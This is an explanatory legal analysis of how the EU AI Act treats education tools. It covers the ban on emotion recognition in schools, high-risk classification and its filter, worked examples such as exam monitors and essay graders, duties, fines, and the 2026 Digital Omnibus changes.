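| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition that infers students' interest or attention | Yes |
| Eye tracking in an online exam that follows where a student looks | No |
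| The same eye tracking, if it also detects anxiety or arousal | Yes |
| Emotion recognition in admission tests | Yes |
| Emotion recognition in role-play training for actors or teachers | No, if the results cannot affect marks or certificates |
| A language-learning app with emotion recognition, used outside an education institution | No |
| The same app, if a school requires students to use it | Yes |

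The two eye-tracking examples show that using the same camera can be lawful or unlawful, depending on what the software is used to infer from the images. An exam-monitoring company may report that a student looked away from the screen eleven times, but not that the student seemed nervous.

The example about attention is easier to dispute. Attention is not obviously an emotion, and it does not appear in recital 18's non-exhaustive list. A provider could argue that its software measures only where pupils are looking. That argument would be more convincing if the software reported gaze direction than if it gave each pupil an "engagement score".

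### Whether software can read emotions from faces

The scientific argument in recital 44 comes almost directly from psychology. The recital lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as the main shortcomings of emotion recognition. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues had named the same three in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on facial expressions. They found that people who feel the same emotion often move their faces differently, that one expression can accompany several emotions, and that researchers had not taken enough account of culture and context. A scowl, for example, may mean anger or concentration, so a system used in a classroom could mistake a concentrating student for an angry one.

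A 2021 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols later measured the first problem by pooling studies of six emotions, including happiness, anger and fear. On average, the full expression that theory predicts accompanied the emotion in only about 13% of cases, or 23% when they also counted partial expressions. Software that relies on the full expression would therefore miss most instances of the emotions it is meant to detect.

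Commercial products have also done worse than people. In 2020 Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight of them on 937 videos of posed and spontaneous expressions. The products identified the intended emotion in 48% to 62% of the videos, compared with 72% for human observers.

In another 2021 study, Alan Cowen and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They used AI to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries, and 16 types of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sporting events, around the world. About 70% of these associations held across 12 regions. Expressions are therefore not arbitrary, and Kolaja's amendment went too far in denying any universal patterns. But the study linked faces to situations and did not measure what the people in the videos felt.

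These studies are several years old, and current AI is probably much better at labelling expressions. A better model can predict more accurately what an observer would say about a face, but the main difficulty would remain, because it cannot find a feeling that the face does not show. Combining the face with voice, heart rate and context might work better, but it would make the monitoring more intrusive.

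### Two objections to the ban's limits

Some critics think the exceptions are too wide. A school could, for instance, install microphones that detect angry voices and call this a safety measure. Some American schools have done so. The news organisation ProPublica tested one of these detectors in 2019 and found that harmless noise such as cheering could set it off.

The Commission's guidelines partly answer this objection by reading the exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and medical reasons do not include general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. This would rule out a system that checks a whole class for signs of burnout. It may not rule out the microphones, because a school could say they were meant to prevent violence. The school would still have to show that they were necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult because the detector cannot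 tell a fight from a celebration.

The other objection is that the ban does not cover emotions inferred from text. According to the guidelines, software uses biometric data if it analyses how someone types, but not if it analyses what they write. A school could therefore scan pupils' essays or chat messages for signs of sadness without breaking Article 5(1)(f), although data protection law would still apply.

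One argument for leaving text out of the ban is that the scientific criticism concerns faces and bodies, whereas people often state their feelings in writing. Including text might also prevent a school from noticing a pupil's message about self-harm. These are good reasons not to ban all text analysis, but they do not answer the argument about power, since refusing to write essays is no easier for pupils than refusing to show their faces. The exclusion also matters more now that many students work with chatbots, to which they may reveal more than they would to a camera. It rests on a recital, a definition and non-binding guidelines rather than the wording of Article 5(1)(f), so the EU's Court of Justice could still read the ban more broadly.

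## Deciding whether an education tool is banned, high-risk or neither

Any decision about a tool should start with the ban, because meeting the high-risk requirements does not make a banned use lawful. Four questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Does the tool infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, in a school or university? If so, the ban applies, unless the tool serves medical or safety reasons. It is then normally high-risk.
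2. Is its intended purpose one of the four in point 3 of Annex III (admission, assessment, placement or exam monitoring)? If not, it is not high-risk as an education tool, though another part of Annex III may cover it.
3. Does it profile people? If so, it is high-risk.
4. Does it meet a condition of the Article 6(3) filter? If so, it escapes high-risk status. If not, it is high-risk.

Most of the detail on these questions comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a consultation draft, on 19 May. It planned to publish a final version by the end of the year but does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts, and some of the draft's examples are open to challenge.

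### Whose description of the purpose counts

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission considers a one-line disclaimer in the terms of service insufficient to avoid high-risk status if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A general-purpose chatbot sold as suitable for almost anything may therefore count as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out uses such as grading.

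If a chatbot's provider has ruled out grading and a university sets it up to mark exams anyway, the university changes the intended purpose. Under Article 25, the university then becomes the provider, with much heavier duties than a deployer. It is less clear whether one teacher pasting essays into a chatbot has the same effect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### What is on the education list

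The draft lists examples under each of the four entries. The European Commission repeats them in *Education and vocational training*, a page on its help site for the AI Act.

| Entry | High-risk | Not on the list | On the list, but exempt through the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Software that evaluates applications | Chatbot that answers questions about applying | Software that sorts applications by level of study |
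| Assessment | Grading of work that counts towards a final result | Pronunciation feedback that only the learner uses | Calculator that averages a teacher's marks |
| Placement | Software that advises teachers on a student's course level | Course suggestions for students, based on their own interests | Software that drafts questions for a teacher's own assessment |
| Exam monitoring | Software that looks for cheating during an exam | Plagiarism checks on homework | Identity checks where a person decides what happens next |

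For assessment, the Commission distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps students improve while they are learning. It considers only summative evaluation high-risk. The classification depends on how the school uses the result, so a learning assistant that writes a progress report after each unit becomes high-risk if the teacher uses the reports to decide final grades.

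This distinction is convenient for schools but fits the Act poorly, because item (b) also covers results used to steer learning. The draft still puts adaptive teaching software outside the list, on the ground that it generally makes no final decisions about a student's education. That is reasonable for a program that chooses the next exercise, but less convincing for one that keeps a pupil on easy material for a year, which could affect the pupil's education as much as a bad grade. A provider of such software would be unwise to rely on the draft alone.

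Plagiarism checks on homework fall outside the exam-monitoring entry. The draft is less clear about plagiarism checks on scripts from a supervised exam, because it counts plagiarism as prohibited behaviour and also covers monitoring that is not in real time.

Software that suggests programmes is not on the high-risk list if it only helps students make their own choices. This probably exempts Kolaja's example, software that recommends computing only to boys, as long as it advises the pupils themselves. If a school used the same software to assign pupils to courses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk, because it reads the list's entry on admission as covering programmes as well as institutions.

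### Why a human reviewer is not enough

The European Commission's position is that a tool is not exempt from high-risk status merely because it only advises and a person makes the decision, as providers often stress. A grading tool is still for grading even if a teacher approves every mark. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense if providing it removed the high-risk status.

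A person's role can matter only under the filter, if it shows that the software's own task is minor. The filter can exempt a system from the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that labels documents "useful" or ranks them goes beyond a procedural task, and software that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision. A provider also cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission looks at what they do together.

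A system that profiles people cannot use the filter. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well someone will do in a course is profiling, but merely recording their age is not. The Commission applies the term broadly, so that it covers a system that assigns children to schools by home address, available places and where their siblings go. On that reading, software that evaluates individual students will rarely qualify for the filter.

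Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. They must document their reasons before selling the system, and an authority can overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### The invigilator example

One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with this broad view of profiling. In it, a human invigilator suspects a student of cheating in an online test because the student keeps looking away or types oddly, and uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The system, trained on known cases of cheating, analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission considers the system exempt because it improves the result of a completed human activity.

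The system appears to meet every part of the definition of profiling, because it processes personal data automatically and evaluates a student's behaviour. The definition expressly covers behaviour, and the system's report is a judgement about behaviour, even if a provider argues that the system examines one incident rather than the student's character. If this is profiling, the system is high-risk whatever the invigilator did first.

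The exemption is doubtful even without profiling, because a suspicion is the start of an investigation, not a completed assessment. The Commission also requires that an "improvement" leave the affected person's legal position unchanged, but this report may lead to formal proceedings.

A better argument for treating such software leniently is that its reports should be more reliable if an invigilator has already picked out the suspicious cases. In the earlier hypothetical, the software flags 80% of cheaters and 3% of honest students. If half of 100 suspected students have cheated, it would produce 40 correct reports and one or two wrong ones. But this assumes that the invigilator and the software make different mistakes, and a student who looks away because of a tic may mislead both.

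The example is probably wrong, and a provider should not build a product around it. If the Commission keeps the example in the final version, it should at least explain why the analysis is not profiling.

### An essay grader

The ban does not apply to software that reads students' essays and proposes marks for a teacher to approve, even if it also comments on an essay's emotional tone. This is because the software analyses text, which is not biometric data.

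The software falls under the assessment entry if the marks count towards a final result, but the draft guidelines place it outside the list if students use it only to improve their drafts.

The provider of the version that gives marks might argue that the tool evaluates an essay and not a person. This argument is weak, because the mark measures what the student has learned. The filter probably wouldn't exempt the tool either, since proposing a mark is neither procedural nor merely preparatory. The grader is therefore high-risk, whether or not a teacher approves the marks.

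The result could differ if the teacher marked the essays first and the software only checked for inconsistencies with the teacher's past marking. Recital 53 of the Act gives nearly the same example of a system that the filter can exempt from the high-risk category.

### A university admissions ranker

Software that ranks university applicants on their grades and personal statements uses no biometric data. If the university added video interviews and the software rated applicants' enthusiasm from their faces, that rating would be banned.

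Ranking applicants for admission is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission includes software whose recommendations could influence the decision, so a ranking tool stays on the list even if an admissions officer makes the final choice. The Commission's reading largely restores the wording that Parliament lost in the trilogue.

The filter does not exempt the program that ranks applicants, so the program is high-risk. Ranking applicants evaluates their abilities, which is profiling, and the Commission also says ranking goes beyond a procedural task. A separate program that only translated transcripts or detected duplicate applications could be exempt, but not if it were part of the ranking.

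### A webcam exam monitor with a "stress" score

A tool that monitors students for signs of cheating may be banned if its supplier adds a stress score based on facial expressions and voice. These are biometric data, so the case depends on whether stress is an emotion. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat detecting anxiety during an online exam as banned, and a stress score is hard to distinguish from that, although the supplier could compare stress to fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state. The ban's exception for medical or safety reasons does not cover preventing cheating.

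The monitor with the score is therefore probably banned. The supplier is not allowed to sell it for use in schools and universities, and a university should not assume that ignoring the score makes using the monitor lawful. Calculating stress from typing rhythm instead would not change this.

If the supplier removes the score, the product is lawful but high-risk. It profiles students by monitoring them during tests and evaluating their behaviour, so it cannot be exempted from the high-risk category. An identity check sold separately could be exempt if a person decided whether the student may continue. Software that ejects students on its own, as Robin Pocornie said happened to her, would not meet that condition.

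### What providers and schools must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these fall on the provider, before the first sale. The provider must reduce the system's risks, consider in particular whether it may harm people under 18, examine the training data for bias, and design the system so that it records events and people can overrule it. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups, which for exam-monitoring software could mean giving error rates by skin tone.

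The provider of an education system then checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Kolaja had objected to this arrangement. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It keeps the documentation for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months.

A school or university must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule it. It must tell students when a system makes or assists decisions about them, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the institution must stop using it and report it.

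Public institutions must register their use of high-risk systems and may not use an unregistered one. Before first using a system, they must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and how students can complain, and send the results to the supervising authority. Private organisations that provide public services, probably including many private schools, must also do this assessment.

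### Maximum fines

Article 99 of the Act sets the limits:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking the main duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure is the limit for most companies, and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a state school may face a much smaller fine than its supplier, or none. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

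### When the rules apply

The ban on emotion recognition has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

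One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that providers could use to comply. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026. Because of the delay, students must wait longer for the records and bias checks that could help them challenge a decision.

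Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk rules cover a system put on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission proposed moving the cut-off along with the start of the rules. If the final law did so, an exam-monitoring system sold to a private university in November 2027 could remain outside the rules until its supplier significantly changed its design.

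### CULT's 2026 opinion and the outcome

CULT opposed the delay in its opinion on the Digital Omnibus, for which Emma Rafowicz of the Socialists and Democrats was rapporteur. The committee adopted the opinion on 5 March 2026 by 18 votes to none, with three abstentions, and the document is dated 6 March. Members of the ECR and two groups further to the right abstained, whereas CULT's 2022 opinion had drawn support from every group.

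| What CULT wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No delay to the high-risk rules | Not met |
| No weakening of the AI literacy duty | Partly met |
| Continued registration of systems that the filter frees | Probably met |
| Safeguards for real-world testing in education | No specific rule in the articles |
| A ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without consent | Largely met |
| No extra time to start marking AI-generated content | Partly met: the extension is two months shorter than the Commission proposed |

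The Commission had proposed that it and the member states only encourage companies and other organisations to train their staff in AI literacy. CULT wanted to keep the 2024 duty, whose wording resembles its own earlier proposal. The final law falls between the two, still requiring providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level.

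The Commission had also proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems they consider exempt through the filter. CULT rightly objected, because schools and authorities would find it harder to discover which providers had exempted themselves. The duty to register probably survived, since the Commission's draft guidelines, which mention the postponement, still list it, and White & Case do not include its removal among the main changes.

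CULT proposed only a recital on testing. It called for safeguards specific to education, clear information for the people affected and "meaningful involvement" of schools when providers test unfinished systems in schools. Article 60 already requires informed consent and appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age. It also requires approval from an authority, but if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test normally counts as approved. The article has no special rule for schools.

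Another CULT amendment would have done more harm than good. It added a sentence to an article on testing AI for bias, prohibiting the collection, processing or use of children's personal data in "any other way". Read literally, this could have prevented a provider from checking whether its exam-monitoring tool worked equally well for children of different ethnic origins. The final article does not contain the sentence.

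Parliament approved the final text on 16 June in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which lists CULT's opinion among the documents Parliament took into account. Such references are a formality and do not show that the opinion changed the law.
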